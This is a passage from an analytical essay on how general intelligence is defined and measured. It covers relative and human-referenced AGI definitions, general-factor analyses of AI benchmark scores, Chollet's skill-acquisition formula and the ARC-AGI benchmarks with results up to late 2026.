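Goals can be chosen just as freely. Gamez points out that in a world that switches at random between 0 and 1, a machine could adopt every possible pattern for the next thousand steps as a goal. One of the patterns is bound to occur, so the machine would succeed without doing anything. McCane (2026) asks whether rewards are inherently arbitrary in this way and proposes a standard choice in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*.

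If any weighting of environments is allowed, every agent counts as intelligent relative to some weighting, and the word no longer distinguishes agents from one another. A relative definition therefore has to say which weightings are acceptable. If the reason for accepting a weighting is itself relative to an environment, the choice of that environment also needs a reason, and the objection becomes an infinite regress. If the reason is not relative, something outside the environment helps determine what intelligence is, so the definition is not purely relative.

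Even if intelligence is always relative to something, it doesn't follow that the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes one agent from another. Speed is also relative, and every object is at rest relative to itself, but speed is still a useful concept because people say what they are measuring it against. A claim about intelligence with a stated weighting of environments can likewise be informative and even surprising.

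But a relative definition of intelligence is less useful for prediction than a relative definition of speed. Someone who knows how fast a train and a car are moving relative to the ground can work out the train's speed relative to the car, but from an agent's score under one weighting we can infer nothing about its score under another unless the environments have something in common. People usually call someone intelligent partly to predict how they will cope with something new, and a purely relative score doesn't support such predictions.

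### Purpose, the actual world and breadth

One way to stop the regress is to choose the weights to suit a purpose. A company that wants software to answer its customers can weight each kind of question by how often customers ask it. This standard comes from the company's needs, which lie outside the environment, and the company doesn't have to justify it theoretically. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), which measures the intelligence of AI systems by how well they compress information, calls the dependence on a distribution and an interface "a feature, not a nuisance", because deployed systems always work under particular conditions.

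This works well for choosing a tool, but a different buyer may get a different ranking, and the person who picks the purpose may benefit from a particular result. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) note that every real agent trains on some restricted family of environments, so the choice of family is a design decision. They favour commercial supply environments such as wholesale and retail trade, because payments and deliveries provide an independent check on success. Both work for Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces. Their reason may be sound, but a hospital or a school would have equally good reasons to choose other environments.

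Another reply is to base the weights on the actual world. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter suggest doing this by making the complexity measure conditional on knowledge about the world. The weight of an environment μ becomes 2^(−K(μ | D)), where D describes what is already known and K(μ | D) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when given D. Suppose a kitchen takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 20 once D includes basic facts about homes and food. Its weight rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰, so complex but familiar tasks can affect the score. Every environment keeps some weight, and the choice of reference machine still matters.

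Someone must also decide what goes into D, and different agents live in different parts of the actual world. If we weight environments by the number of organisms in them, the surroundings of microbes will dominate. If we instead weight them by what each agent encounters, an agent can improve its score by staying in easy environments. Chen discusses a similar difficulty for theories on which the brain tries to minimise surprise, which seem to imply that an animal should find a dark room and never leave. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, proposes a narrower standard based on embodied social interaction. This standard suits people and robots that live among them, but it gives no reason to judge an octopus by it.

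The remaining reply is to require breadth as well as fit, so an agent must do well across many different environments within the chosen range. This excludes the stone and the thermostat without favouring any particular environment. The definition also needs a minimum level of success, because an agent can be equally bad in every environment, and a rule that prevents nearly identical environments from counting as different ones.

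Gamez has a remedy for near-copies. One adds up an agent's scores in several environments and multiplies the total by

K(all the environments together) / (sum of K for each environment separately)

The factor is close to 1 for two unrelated environments, so both scores count in full, and close to one half for two nearly identical ones, so the second score adds almost nothing. A thermostat that works in a thousand similar rooms would score little more than it would for working in just one.

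Kolmogorov complexity again makes the measure depend on the choice of reference machine, but that choice matters less here than in Legg and Hutter's weights because complexity appears in a ratio instead of an exponent. A difference of a few hundred bits between machines hardly changes the ratio when the descriptions are a million bits long. But the factor only corrects for repetition within a set of environments, and someone still has to choose the set.

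## Whether human intelligence counts as general

The range of environments that humans handle is a likely first choice for defining general intelligence. Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) use it, on the assumption that human intelligence is general. In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun rejected this assumption on a podcast. The Decoder quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that the term really means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. As an example, he said that "we suck" at chess because human memory is too small to search through the tree of possible moves.

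Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, citing the no free lunch theorem. But he wrote that a general system can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

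The two men agree on more than their tone suggests, since both think people are finite and partly specialised. They disagree about whether "general" describes what a system can do within its limits or what it could do without them. Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors made LeCun's case at greater length in their February 2026 paper.

### The argument from chess

People usually call humans general for one of two reasons. One is that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that humanity as a whole can train its members for almost any job, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans are general. In their view, evolution made people good at what they needed for survival. Walking and seeing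 therefore feel easy, though they are hard to program, while chess feels hard but turned out to be easy for computers.

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He shows how far humans can adapt to chess, yet today it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. So Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They conclude that people adapt superbly, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle.

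The example doesn't support that conclusion very well, because it shows that machines reach a higher level at one task, whereas generality concerns the range of tasks. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats level and generality as independent. In his view, pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Chess is also awkward evidence for evolved specialisation, because playing it didn't help our ancestors survive. Goldfeder and colleagues do claim only that people can't adapt to many such tasks "at a high level", but "high" then means high compared with a computer, which is no more objective than a comparison with other people.

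Better evidence would be a pair of tasks with the same structure, one of which people find much harder. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Most people struggle to keep track of the threats. Now write the numbers in a square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The winning sets are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals, so the game is noughts and crosses, which children play easily. To a program, the two versions differ only in their labels. People find noughts and crosses easy because they can see the lines, which suggests that their skill depends on a specialised visual system. But a player who discovers the square can draw it and play well. People seem to have specialised abilities and also a way to turn unfamiliar problems into ones those abilities can handle.

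### What "anything computable" means for a finite learner

Hassabis's claim conflates carrying out a program with learning one. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program step by step, so in that sense people are universal computers. So is a 1980s home computer with unlimited storage. People could therefore, in principle, perform any computable task if they had the instructions, but this doesn't mean they could work out the instructions themselves.

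No computable learner can learn everything computable, even with unlimited data. Suppose a learner predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. A program can generate the sequence by running a copy of the learner and always writing the digit it doesn't predict. The sequence is computable, yet the learner is wrong every time. A second learner with enough extra time to simulate the first could predict this sequence perfectly, but the same method produces another sequence that the second learner always gets wrong.

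The claim that human intelligence is general can be defended by adding "given enough time and memory", if "enough" may depend on the task. Every computable sequence can be learned with some amount of time and memory, but no fixed amount is enough for all of them. A person's time and memory are limited, so we can infer little about what they can learn from what would be possible with more.

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to the appeal to unlimited resources. They don't think it is obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines, and they argue that even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of all possible functions. That fraction is certainly tiny. A rule that answers yes or no to every string of 100 bits may need a table of more than 10³⁰ answers, far more than all the world's computers could store, and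 almost none of these rules has a much shorter description. But the fraction is also tiny for thermostats and data centres, so it can't show that people are specialised compared with anything else. Counting functions this way also gives every function equal weight, as the no free lunch theorem does.

The Turing-machine argument does help explain why tools extend human abilities so far. Many human limits are limits of quantity, and writing things down relaxes them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that mathematics, writing and scientific reasoning all appeared after the human brain had stopped evolving substantially. If the brain could support so many abilities it was never selected for, it is fair to call it more general than an organ that could not. This comparison doesn't require people to be able to learn everything.

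### Humans as the yardstick

Other researchers take people as the standard. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that the usual description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, doesn't specify which tasks or which people. They rate systems separately on generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and performance (how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill). For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

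A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The next level requires reaching the 99th percentile, and the highest requires outperforming every human. An AGI must be able to learn new skills but need not perform physical tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "emerging", one level below "competent".

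By this standard, no individual person is a competent AGI. Hardly anyone could match the median translator, accountant and programmer, let alone the median specialist in most skills. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, defends the comparison by arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not randomly selected people. That is a good reason if the question is what AI could do to the labour market, but it makes "human level" mean the level of a whole workforce.

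It also matters whether a definition requires an agent to do most of what people can do or all of it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) has separate grades for agents that succeed in the majority of human cognitive domains and for those that can do all human cognitive tasks. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he named no definition or test. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. A few such failures would show that Astra can't do everything people can, but it could still be able to do most of it.

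Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead compare AI with an individual. They define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and they reject the combined knowledge and skills of all people as the standard. Their ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

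| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because they couldn't, for example, recall a conversation from the previous day. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide this weakness by giving models very long inputs, which is expensive and doesn't scale to weeks of experience. These scores describe older models. A newer model, Astra, has scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, although that is evidence about only one of the ten abilities.

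GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so its total is higher under any weighting that counts at least one of the abilities on which it improved. How far it falls short of 100% depends more on the weighting. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted as a single ability, its total would fall from 57% to 47%. Merging the two kinds of long-term memory instead would raise it to 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a total can hide a crippling gap, since a system could score 90% and still have no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability.

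Their case for the human standard is that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". If people are general, being able to do everything they can is sufficient for generality. But we can't tell from a single example which of its features generality requires. A blind adult would lose most or all of the 10% for vision, and nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. The same doubt applies to the speed section, which includes moving a mouse pointer quickly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds the reference group precise but points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

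In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to make human comparisons more rigorous. Their Google DeepMind team includes Legg, who had helped devise a measure that deliberately made no reference to humans. They argue that existing efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same private tests, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each of ten faculties, but the profiles they present are hypothetical.

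The ten faculties listed by Burnell and colleagues differ from the other ten. Attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition are separate faculties on their list, but mathematics and literacy are not. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware. They call the list a starting point and think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. So researchers who agree to measure AI against people still have to choose the tasks and how to weight them.

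### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues reject all these definitions. They require a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, so that some system could in theory meet it, internally consistent, so that anything it calls general really is, and assessable, with a clear metric for progress. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition is infeasible for any finite system, the one from Morris and colleagues is also infeasible, and the one from Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because human cognition isn't general. They reject Hassabis's phrase "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" for the same reason and because it leaves out physical tasks. OpenAI's charter speaks of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues list this definition twice, once as not assessable and once as inconsistent. The second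 entry attributes it to Morris and colleagues, who had only quoted it.

The charge of inconsistency works only if "general" means unlimited, and in ordinary use it often doesn't. A general hospital treats many kinds of illness but still sends some patients elsewhere. Hassabis's complaint about confusing general with universal intelligence applies here. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that words matter when they name a field's goal, and that calling humans general encourages researchers to imitate them. That may be a reason to choose a different word, but it doesn't make the definitions contradictory.

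The verdict on Morris and colleagues is also hard to defend. Their definition requires good performance on most human cognitive tasks, and humanity already performs all of those tasks with finite resources. Building one system that can do them all may take a lot of resources, but no theorem about infinitely many tasks rules it out.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They measure this by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They say the idea is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but they don't want to call it general or use humans as the benchmark.

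Taken literally, the proposal isn't feasible, because an adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly and no system can learn to exceed that. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix this. The emphasis on learning makes the rest more plausible, because a system that can learn any of a million skills doesn't have to hold them all in memory at once. The proposal is also consistent, since the definition isn't presented as general.

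Defining intelligence by speed of learning does much worse on assessability. Suppose one system needs 2 hours to learn bookkeeping and 200 to learn surgery, and another needs 20 hours for each. If the two skills count equally, the second system is much faster on average, at 20 hours against 101. If bookkeeping has 95% of the weight, the first is faster, at about 12 hours against 20. Measuring speed of learning therefore requires a task distribution, just as measuring performance does. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition because an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks, and they call testing skills one by one "a Sisyphean endeavor". But measuring how fast a system learns also requires giving it particular tasks to learn.

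Goldfeder and colleagues use the word "utility" to exclude an infinite number of useless tasks, but they leave it undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, and say the choice is largely separate from their argument. It can't be separate from the measurement, because it determines which tasks count. In Information Age, the AI governance researcher Rebecca Johnson says of OpenAI's charter that deciding what work is economically valuable involves "a value judgement". Deciding which tasks have utility involves one too. The proposal usefully moves attention from what a system can do to what it can learn, but it meets Goldfeder and colleagues' third criterion no better than the definitions they reject.

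### The general factor in people

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, to mean *g*, Spearman's common factor in people's test scores, which typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in those scores. The finding is robust. Krakauer cites research in which the factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and other work in which *g* predicted job performance and education.

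But *g* describes differences between people, so it doesn't measure how much the species can do. If everyone became equally able to navigate by echoes, the human range would be wider, but the correlations among the old tests would stay the same. A strong general factor can also appear among things with a narrow range of abilities. If some pocket calculators have slower chips than others, they will be slower at adding, multiplying and dividing, so one factor will explain nearly all the differences between the calculators, although they can only do arithmetic.

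The factor also doesn't have to correspond to any single thing in the brain. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares it to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that doesn't explain how cars move. In his view, *g* sums up many contributors to the brain's efficiency, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. Others have suggested that different tests draw on overlapping sets of small processes, or that abilities help each other develop. Either would produce positive correlations between test scores without a central faculty of intelligence.

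These correlations do affect what "human level" means in a profile like the one Burnell and colleagues propose. They describe a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. Half of people beat the median on each faculty, but far fewer do so on all ten. Only about one person in a thousand would if the faculties were unrelated, and one in eleven would if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5. So a system could fall below the median on one faculty and still have a better all-round profile than most people.

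### A general factor in AI models

Krakauer looked for a similar factor in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. The data covered 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the scores were available. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap for reliable comparison, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

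To find the general factor, Krakauer used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If all pairs of *K* tests have the same correlation *r*, which is not negative, its share of the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

With five tests, the share is therefore 20% if the tests are unrelated and 100% if they are perfectly correlated. It was 90% for the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Ilić and Gignac found 66% in an earlier study of 591 models.

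Much of the 90% reflects progress over time. Later models are better at nearly everything, so their abilities correlate very highly, as they would in a sample of children aged five to fifteen. When Krakauer removed the average improvement with release date, the share fell to 77%. That is still more than chance could plausibly explain, so there is a general factor among these models. It might come from a common design or from training on much the same text.

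The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. The factor's share on the five benchmarks was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to laboratories moving from a shared approach of building ever larger models to more specialised designs. But each figure comes from only seven models. The tests show that each period has a general factor, but they don't directly establish that the later one is weaker. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. As models approach the maximum on a benchmark, their scores have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations even if the models have not become more specialised.

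On four benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, for models released after September 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. A second factor seemed to appear, separating long reasoning from breadth of recall. But this group contained only four models, too few to test statistically, and no second factor passed the test in any larger group. Krakauer calls the evidence for a second factor descriptive.

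Krakauer also reports that with the general factor removed, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. Most of this pattern is arithmetic, because what remains of each score is roughly its distance above or below the model's own overall level, and a model can't be above its own level on everything. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The exceptions may be more informative. Scores on hard mathematics still correlated positively with scores on hard science questions, as did school arithmetic with coding, but the first of these correlations fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two periods.

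Krakauer suggests that claims that a model is approaching AGI should be about such correlations. But a correlation is measured across a group of models, so no single model has one. The general factor can weaken even as every model in the group becomes more capable. If every model answered every question correctly, the scores would not vary, and there would be no general factor.

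## Intelligence as efficient learning under limits

The proposal from Goldfeder and colleagues to rate systems by how fast they learn reflects an older view that intelligence is the ability to do well with limited means. The AI researcher Pei Wang has defended a version of this view since the 1990s, defining intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system has insufficient resources when its computing power is fixed and it must often act before considering everything relevant. Its knowledge is insufficient when it meets problems for which it has no ready method and may have to revise its beliefs.

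By Wang's definition, a program that looks up every move in a complete table isn't intelligent, because it already has all the knowledge it needs. AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, isn't intelligent either. It doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has unlimited computation and never has to decide what is worth thinking about.

### Do limits belong in the definition?

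Legg and Hutter replied that resource limits in a definition are either unnecessary or wrong. If limits are unavoidable, every agent has them and the definition needn't mention them. If they are avoidable, someone may one day build vastly more powerful computers, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They use the example of a rat with human abilities but a smaller brain to argue that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used.

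The first half of this argument is weak. Every car burns fuel, but fuel consumption is still worth measuring because some cars burn more than others. The second half is a problem for Wang, who makes scarcity a condition for having any intelligence.

Suppose two rats learn to play chess equally well, one in a week and the other in ten years. Most people would call the first rat brighter. This example covers only one kind of resource, learning time. Legg and Hutter's measure partly accounts for it, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning. But the measure doesn't penalise an agent for the computation it uses or for what it knew at the start. A rat born with a complete knowledge of chess would score at least as high as one that had to work the game out. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether built-in knowledge should count as intelligence.

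### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that general intelligence should not be defined across all environments. A developer can produce skill at almost any task by writing the necessary knowledge into the program, as the builders of Deep Blue did, or by supplying huge amounts of training data. He describes a table that stores past situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, although it can barely generalise.

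A person who plays chess well must have been able to learn it, but a machine's skill may reflect only the intelligence of the people who built it. Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes into account priors (what the system knows about a task before it starts), experience (the relevant information it receives while practising) and generalisation difficulty (how far the final test goes beyond the practice).

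### The formula

In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the required skill level and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only courses after which the system reaches the required level, so a system that falls short after a quarter of the possible courses gets no credit for those.

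G, P and E stand for generalisation difficulty, priors and experience. All three are fractions of K(S), the complexity of the shortest program S that performs the task well enough:

P = [K(S) − K(S | system at the start)] / K(S)

E = Σ [K(S | system now) − K(S | system now, new data)] / K(S)

G = K(S | system at the start, simplest program that fits the practice) / K(S)

P is the share of the solution that the system already contains. E adds up how much the system could learn about the solution from each step of practice. If the system fails to absorb some information and needs to see it again, that information counts again. G is the share of the solution that would still be missing after combining the system's initial knowledge with the simplest program that performs perfectly during practice.

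Suppose S takes 1,000 bits, ω and θ are both 1, and three systems always reach the required skill.

| System | P | E | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.20 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Solution almost built in | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two systems start with 200 bits of the solution. The fast learner absorbs the other 800 bits the first time it sees them, while the slow learner has to see most of them about three times. They end up equally skilled, but the fast learner scores two and a half times as high. The third system needs hardly any practice but scores lowest. Its built-in knowledge raises P and also limits G, since practice can't increase the amount of the solution that is missing.

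P and E can't both be small for a system that ends up with S itself. A program must either start with the information about the solution or receive it, so the two add up to at least about 1. The fast learner in the table is therefore as efficient as it could be.

When a task has generalisation difficulty, the shortest rule that fits past examples can fail on new ones. In one of Chollet's examples, a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true", then must label −0.1, for which the right answer is "true". The shortest rule, "true above zero", gets this wrong. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping information that seemed useless in the past.

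But if the simplest rule does work in the new situations, G is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. Someone who continued Legg and Hutter's sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 would get no credit, which seems too strict. Finding the simplest rule can be extremely hard, and no program can do it in every case. The formula leaves out this difficulty because it counts only information, so a system that needs a century of computing to find a short rule gets the same score as one that finds it at once.

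Chollet's definition takes account of Wang's limits on knowledge but not the limits on resources, though he mentions that efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk could be added. He doesn't present it as the only valid definition. A dialogue in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) reaches the reasonable middle position that the everyday notion of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, but efficient learning is surely one sign of it.

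### Why Chollet chose a human scope

The values ω determine which tasks count. An evaluator could base them on simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do, but Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all intelligence. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so fitness would have a general factor much like *g*. Human bodies evolved in the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but they would be useless on Venus or in interstellar space.

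His evidence that minds are also specialised is better than the argument from chess. Given a few points on a map, people quickly find a round trip close to the shortest possible, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a simple rule of choosing the farthest point. Only the first task resembles the navigation that people evolved to do. People also solve shape-packing puzzles very well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

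These examples show that human intelligence isn't universal, but they don't rule out a measure that covers all environments. Legg and Hutter never claimed that human intelligence was universal. Chollet calls a human frame of reference "necessary", but his main reason is the practical one that human tasks are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He also calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". His definition is therefore relative to a chosen set of environments.

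Within the human scope, a fair comparison has to control for priors. Measuring them exactly is impractical, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and using tasks that require nothing beyond what people know from birth. He takes his list of this innate knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to the theory, infants expect the world to contain solid objects that persist and push each other on contact, and agents that pursue goals. They also have a basic sense of small numbers and geometry, including distance and the difference between inside and outside. A test based on this list can't use words, arrows or pictures of cats. Chollet acknowledges that psychologists haven't settled exactly what is innate.

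### From puzzles to games without instructions

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly because K is uncomputable, and Chollet uses it as a guide for designing a test. The same paper introduces that test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), which has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of input and output grids linked by a rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern. The test taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. They get three attempts, and an answer with even one wrong cell earns no credit.

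The design controls the quantities in the formula without measuring them. Giving everyone the same few examples limits experience, and relying on core knowledge is meant to equalise priors. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't write the answers into a program. He didn't generate the puzzles automatically, because anyone who figured out how the generator worked could solve them all. The score is the share of puzzles solved. He warned that nobody had measured the generalisation difficulty or shown that the scores predicted anything else, and that overlap between puzzles might allow shortcuts.

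The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same format, but the puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. A year later the foundation moved to games with ARC-AGI-3, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select cells. Without being told what the keys do or how to win, the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it, over several levels that build on each other.

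The foundation made 25 games public as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. The designers considered two games too similar if they could find one program that solved both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is a practical counterpart to Gamez's correction for nearly identical environments.

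Scoring depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap that gives only a little extra credit for beating the human figure. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, and then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%.

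*ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. Many games had six or more successful players. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median of those who finished it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first used an even stricter standard, the second-best player, but switched to more typical play because a lucky run could determine the baseline.

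Counting actions roughly measures what Chollet's formula calls experience, since every action gives the player new information. But it leaves out computation, because an AI can reason for any length of time between moves and only moves that affect the game count. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* partly makes up for this by showing the cost of each run alongside the score.

### The scores so far

Progress on the first puzzles was slow. In 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried many combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024, the best competition entry, a system that continued training while it worked on the test, scored 53.5%. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, made language models competitive.

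The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By December 2025, the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles in December 2026, and that the best scored 91.25%.

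ARC-AGI-3 went from almost impossible to nearly solved in less than a year. These are leading results on the hidden games that the foundation uses to test the major companies' models:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). All five scores are for the foundation's standard setup. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software through which a model takes a test) that preserved its reasoning between moves.

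The way models played changed too. In May, analysts at ARC Prize read 160 game records and found that models often understood an action's local effect but misunderstood the game as a whole. The models also sometimes kept a wrong theory or dropped a correct one. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt describes how Astra wrote the rules of unfamiliar games as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

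### What the rise in scores shows

One could conclude that AI has now met Chollet's definition. Astra learned games it had never seen, without instructions, and generally needed less practice than people did. The test was built to detect this kind of learning, and the result is strong evidence that Astra learned efficiently during the test.

But the formula divides by both priors and experience, and ARC-AGI-3 measures only experience. A game can avoid words and cultural symbols without limiting what the player already knows. A model may have learned a lot about games and puzzles during training, and nobody knows how much of that helps with the hidden games. If training had already given the model most of the solution, it would resemble the third system in the table of learners, which needed little practice and had a low score. People also bring knowledge from a lifetime of experience, so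 it isn't clear whether they or the models have the advantage.

Some researchers try to keep priors small by training a model from scratch. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small model that reached 44% on the public evaluation puzzles after an hour and a half of training. Vakde considers ARC-AGI-1 far from solved, leaving aside large language models and systems trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. Faisal mentions another small model, with 76 million parameters, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. These results suggest that prior training accounts for part of other systems' high scores, but small models also have less computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prior knowledge.

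The score also leaves out computation. Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or about $475 per game, while the human testers received up to about $21 per game. Prices fall quickly and don't measure computation exactly, but someone who agrees with Wang that limited resources are essential would want the score to include cost.

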